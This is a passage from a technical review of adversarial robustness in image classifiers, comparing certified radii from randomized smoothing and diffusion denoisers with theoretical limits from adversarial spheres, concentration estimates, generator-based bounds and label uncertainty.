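| 2.0 | 7% | below 18% |

The upper limits in the last column are the certified accuracies of the new networks. At a distance of 1.0, for example, fewer than 38% of images withstood the attack. Certified accuracy is 38% at a distance of about 0.6, so at that percentile the attack's distance was at most about 1.6 times the guaranteed distance. The same calculation at other distances gives limits on this ratio of up to about 1.8. These limits are rough because each curve takes the best of several networks at every distance, so a certified accuracy and an accuracy under attack may come from different networks.

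A typical ratio below 2 is fairly close to linear behaviour. Several equally close wrong classes could produce a ratio of about 1.3 without any curvature, because the guarantee treats all errors as if they had gone to a single wrong class.

Attackers often see only the labels that a classifier returns. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against such attacks in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*. The settings that gave large guaranteed radii were very different from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy. A large guaranteed radius is therefore a poor guide to which settings work best against a particular attacker.

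*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still calls the gap between guaranteed and measured robustness notable. It derives a new radius from both the class probabilities and a limit on how quickly the base network's output can change, since the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius than Cohen and colleagues'.

### How far have the guaranteed distances risen?

At a fixed σ, the guaranteed radius in the two-class formula grows only if the classifier makes fewer errors in noise. Salman and colleagues' training reduced these errors and raised certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, which doesn't necessarily reduce errors in noise, helped noticeably less.

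Carlini and colleagues made larger gains with the diffusion denoisers. The table compares their ImageNet results with the original ones and shows the highest error rate under noise at which an image still counts as certified.

| Distance | σ | Noise error rate required | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 49% | 71.1% |
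| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 37% | 54.3% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.13% | 12% | 13.1% |

The gain almost disappears in the last row because the denoiser hardly increased the number of images with error rates as low as 0.13%, even though it raised the vote's accuracy on clean images at σ = 1 from 44% to 60%. An earlier method that combines several networks certified 23.4% of images at this distance.

Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds false details when the noise is strong. A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. This produces sharp images, but sometimes of the wrong object. Carlini's team therefore ran the model for a single step, which gives a blurrier but more faithful image. They first matched the model's noise schedule to σ, so that the input had the amount of noise the model was trained to handle.

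Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped, even when it was used at only one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 60.1% accurate on images from a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate on images from one trained across the full range. A later multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising the accuracy of a wide residual network at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%.

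The classifiers in the ImageNet results were trained on extra data, but that doesn't explain all of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and a denoiser, both trained only on CIFAR-10, reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 after the network was fine-tuned on denoised images. The best version, which used extra data, reached 65.5%.

In 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues reported the highest certified ℓ2 accuracies so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, they reported 64% certified accuracy at a distance of 1, apparently with σ = 0.5. That is ten points above Carlini and colleagues' figure, though the small test sample makes the difference uncertain.

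*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) took a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy of an ImageNet image, instead of using one. This lowered accuracy on clean images but raised certified accuracy, because the extra vote made the right answer even more frequent on images that were already easy.

In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reported much larger gains on CIFAR-10, with nearly a tenth of the usual computation. At an ℓ1 distance of 3, the method's certified accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method the paper lists. The ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, is never shorter than the ℓ2 distance and usually much longer, so an ℓ1 guarantee of 3 covers far fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 guarantee of 3.

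The method also estimates the effect of noise from a local linear approximation of the network, not from sampling alone. If the approximation underestimates the error rate under noise, the computed radius is too large. Because the method relies on this approximation, its results can't serve as independent evidence that networks behave linearly under noise.

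## Does the agreement survive when errors are counted on the data instead of on noise?

We can also measure the error rate μ without added noise, as the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier gets wrong. For images, this test error is far from determining the distances between test examples and their nearest errors, though it nearly does so for one artificial dataset. If test error did determine these distances, a 1% test error would be enough to work out how close the adversarial examples must be, and the only way to make a classifier more robust would be to make it more accurate.

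### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, built a dataset with a known geometry. Its points lie on two spheres around the origin in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. A perfect classifier only has to check whether the point is more than 1.15 from the origin.

For errors that cover a given share of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point is longest if they fill a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, and a cap that covers a share μ of the sphere begins about

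Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

away from it. This is the longest mean distance that any classifier with test error μ can have, to a good approximation. (The paper's proof has an extra factor of √2, which must be a slip, since the simulated caps in the same paper match the formula without it.)

This formula is the one for the implied distance, with σ = 1/√n, which is 0.045 here. The two match because the inner sphere is almost identical to the cloud of noisy copies around a single point at the origin. A test point in this dataset therefore corresponds to a noisy image, not a clean one, which is why the formula is a limit for every classifier.

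With a test error of 1%, the mean distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Doubling that limit to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures on this task: a small network that squares its hidden values, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, and one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each on training sets of five sizes and took measurements at several stages of training. They measured distances by running PGD along the sphere, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that every error they found was a possible data point. All the networks came close to the optimal curve, and the largest architecture did so in much the same way as the simplest.

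### Networks too accurate for the plot

The plot leaves out networks whose errors are too rare to count. One of them, a two-layer ReLU network trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. PGD still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

Finding no errors among 10 million inner points makes an error rate above 3 in 10 million unlikely, though it doesn't quite establish a rate as low as 1 in 10 million. The optimal curve gives a distance of 0.22 at the higher rate and 0.23 at the lower one, so the network reached at most about 80% of the longest possible distance. A weak attack would overestimate the network's distance, so it could only make the shortfall look smaller than it is. If the errors had filled a cap at a distance of 0.18, the 10 million points would have included well over 200 errors.

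The shortfall probably grew during training. The mean distance settled near 0.18 early on, while the average loss on fresh data kept falling to below 10⁻⁹.

The squaring network shows how errors can be so rare and still be close. After a suitable rotation of the input, it computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It is perfect only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. A random point spreads its length almost evenly over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can instead shift the point towards the coordinates with the highest weights. After training on a million points, 394 of the 500 weights were outside the correct range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at only about 10⁻¹¹. With 50 million fresh training points, the network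 learned a perfect solution.

The number of dimensions matters too. In up to about 60 dimensions, the ReLU network could learn the task so well that PGD found no errors. In 100 dimensions, PGD found errors at a mean distance of 0.7.

### Handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the digits vary most, and placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the training images lay beyond the boundary. They treated everything beyond it as the error set, which they measured on the test images. The table compares this artificial error set with a second one and with two trained networks.

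| Error set | Test error | Mean distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The ordinary network makes fewer errors than the first half-space, but its errors are about five times closer. Therefore, no one can prove that a 1% test error on MNIST forces errors to be as close as 1.3.

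The figure of 5.0 came from the early attacks on the adversarially trained network. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat shorter, but Schott and colleagues found a median of only 1.4 with a wider range of attacks. The distances for both trained networks are therefore far below 6.59.

The two half-spaces differ so much because the digits vary by very different amounts in different directions. Let s be the standard deviation of the data in the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary. If the data are roughly normal in that direction, the mean distance to the boundary is about

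s · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

The table's distances then imply that s is about 2.8 for the first half-space and 0.023 for the second, a ratio of more than 100. On the sphere, s is 1/√n in every direction, so all flat boundaries with the same error rate are equally far away. On MNIST, we can't infer much about distance from test error unless we also know the boundary's orientation. The boundary has to separate the digits, which limits its possible orientations.

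General theorems have the same difficulty. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) consider the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If each class fills more than ½exp(−πε²) of the cube, some images must have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. But real images fill a tiny part of the cube. If a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, it would fill 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, and the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only within a distance of 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not its dimension, is the main cause of susceptibility to attack.

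### Searching for the most robust error set

One half-space on MNIST shows that better error sets exist, but not how good they can get. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, addressed this question by searching for a region that contains at least a chosen share of the images and gains as few as possible when widened by the attack's limit. If a classifier erred only in this region, its test error would be the share of images in the region, and its error rate under attack would be the share in the widened region.

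For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and counted everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 attacks, the error set was a union of balls centred on training images. They chose each region using one set of images and measured it on another, because a complicated region can overfit the first set.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. They extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to data with unequal variances. In ℓ2, the largest standard deviation in any direction replaces σ, and only a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction reaches the limit. They therefore start their search from the principal components of the images. They also try versions that put more weight on a few pixels, because these can do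 better against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data and attack limit | Error set | Test error | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Madry and colleagues' network | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | Union of balls (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
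| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | Schott and colleagues' robust network | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues' network | 12.7% | 53.0% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues thought Madry and colleagues' MNIST network was close to the limit, since 10.7% is not much more than 8.3%. The half-space results showed that the boxes had been a poor choice. Prescott and colleagues also tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data for which the right answer was 26.0%. The half-space search gave 26.4%, and the box search gave 89.8%.

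Apart from sampling error, these searches can only underestimate how robust an error set can be, because a better region may exist outside the family of shapes they cover. The gap between the trained networks and the best possible error set is therefore at least as large as the table suggests, and test error explains very little of these networks' vulnerability.

However, both groups say that a learning algorithm may be unable to find a classifier with such an error set. The classifier would have to misclassify every image inside the region and no others, and the region has nothing to do with what the images show. For Gaussian data with equal variances and an ℓ∞ attack, for example, the best half-space depends on a single pixel.

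### Limits from image generators

A different approach is to prove a limit for every classifier, using a generator in place of the real distribution of images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a generator network that turns a latent vector of 100 numbers into an image. The latent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variances, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them directly. If small changes to the latent vector cause only small changes to the image, the limit carries over to images.

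This limit doesn't depend on test error, because it concerns the distance to any change of label. With ten equally common classes, 90% of the distribution has a different label from any given image, so the limit applies even to a perfect classifier.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Each figure is the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a fraction of the average length of a latent vector or image.

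| | Change to the latent vector | Change to another generated image | Any change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG network | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide residual network | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide residual network, adversarially trained | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the networks' adversarial distances are between a sixth and a quarter of the limit. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they are about 40% of it. For arbitrary changes to a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is more than 400 times the distance for the ordinary networks and 50 times the distance for the adversarially trained one.

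Much of this gap comes from the limit itself, which treats the image as if it changed at nearly the fastest possible rate no matter which way the latent vector moves.

In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tightened the limit by using a separate generator for each class, since images vary less within a class than across classes. On MNIST, a single generator for all digits had given no useful limit for ℓ2 distances below 3. The team also trained the classifiers on generated images, so that the limit and the measurements applied to the same distribution. On ten ImageNet classes, the limit on accuracy under attacks of length 2 was 81.8%, and the best network reached 49.1%. For attacks of length 3, the limit was 80.0% and the best network reached 27.8%.

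Even this limit is very loose. For the generated digits, a test error of 1.5% and the fastest reported rate of change, about 10, allow a median distance of over 20. That is more than twice the norm of a typical MNIST image, so replacing the image with black would be a smaller change.

### Errors where people disagree

The most robust error sets lie away from where sensible classifiers make mistakes. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, show this with two Gaussian classes whose true boundary runs halfway between them. The most robust error set of a given size is a half-space on the far side of one class, where every point and all its neighbours clearly belong to that class. Any sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its mistakes near the true boundary.

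Where the errors lie can change the distance a good deal. Suppose each class centre is three standard deviations from the true boundary and the test error is 1%. If the errors are on the far side of one class, the mean distance to them is about 5.1 standard deviations. If they fill a strip next to the true boundary, because the classifier's boundary is slightly too far to one side, the mean distance is about 2.5.

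To apply this idea to CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used labels that many people had given to each test image. They define an image's *label uncertainty* as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone who labeled it agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if they all choose the same other label. The average was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error sets with an average of at least 0.17.

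For networks with a clean error rate of about 8% and ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, accounting for label uncertainty lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so label uncertainty explained about a third of the gap between that network and the original limit. The most robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 study exceeded 70%, but much of the gap between 66% and 82% remains.

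The effect also depends on the chosen error rate. At a clean error rate of 5%, the limit fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The estimates for ℓ2 attacks at the same clean error rate follow.

| ℓ2 distance | Limit without label uncertainty | Limit with label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

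For comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured had no error within a distance of 0.5 for 72% of the images it classified correctly, and none within 1.0 for 40%.

Zhang and Evans suggest that images with uncertain labels may be a more fundamental cause of the vulnerability than the geometry of the data. One of their experiments limits how much such images can explain. They let a robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty, and its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had been failing on all of those images, so it had been failing on most of them. But it still failed on about 40% of the remaining images, and people mostly agree about what the remaining images show.

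*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives limits that don't depend on test error. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attack of length at most ε can turn either one into the image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two originals. If 10% of all images formed such pairs, every classifier would have an error rate of at least 5% under attack, even if its test error were zero.

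### Why noise predicts the distance better

The gap on real data is compatible with the results for Gaussian noise, where Ford and colleagues found networks close to the isoperimetric bound. Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions, so a flat boundary reaches the bound whichever way it faces. On real data, a flat boundary reaches the bound only if it is perpendicular to the direction in which the data varies most.

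Suppose an image at the centre of the MNIST data is 0.233 from each of two flat boundaries. With σ = 0.1, either boundary produces errors on 1% of the noisy copies. The first boundary lies across the direction in which the data's standard deviation s is 2.8, and the second across the direction in which s is 0.023. If the data are normal, about 47% of all images are on the far side of the first boundary, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ are on the far side of the second. The noise error rate correctly gives the same distance for both boundaries, even though the first misclassifies nearly half the images and the second almost none.

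Ordinary MNIST networks show the same contrast. The median distance implied by their error rates under noise was within about 20% of the measured median, whereas their test error rates are consistent with errors at least five times farther away than they are.

Test error also misses most of the errors that attacks find, because the data distribution would not produce those images. In the CIFAR-10 results from the image generator, an unrestricted attack changed the ordinary wide residual network's label at about one-thirtieth of the distance needed by an attack that had to produce another generated image. Adversarial training increased the distance tenfold for the unrestricted attack but by only 40% for the restricted one. It mainly increased the distance to errors that a test set would never contain. Gaussian noise can reach some of those errors because it also takes images off the data distribution.

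After finding the gap on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that image classifiers also make mistakes under large, visible noise, and suggested that these mistakes might be related to adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues, including Gilmer, tested that idea the following year.
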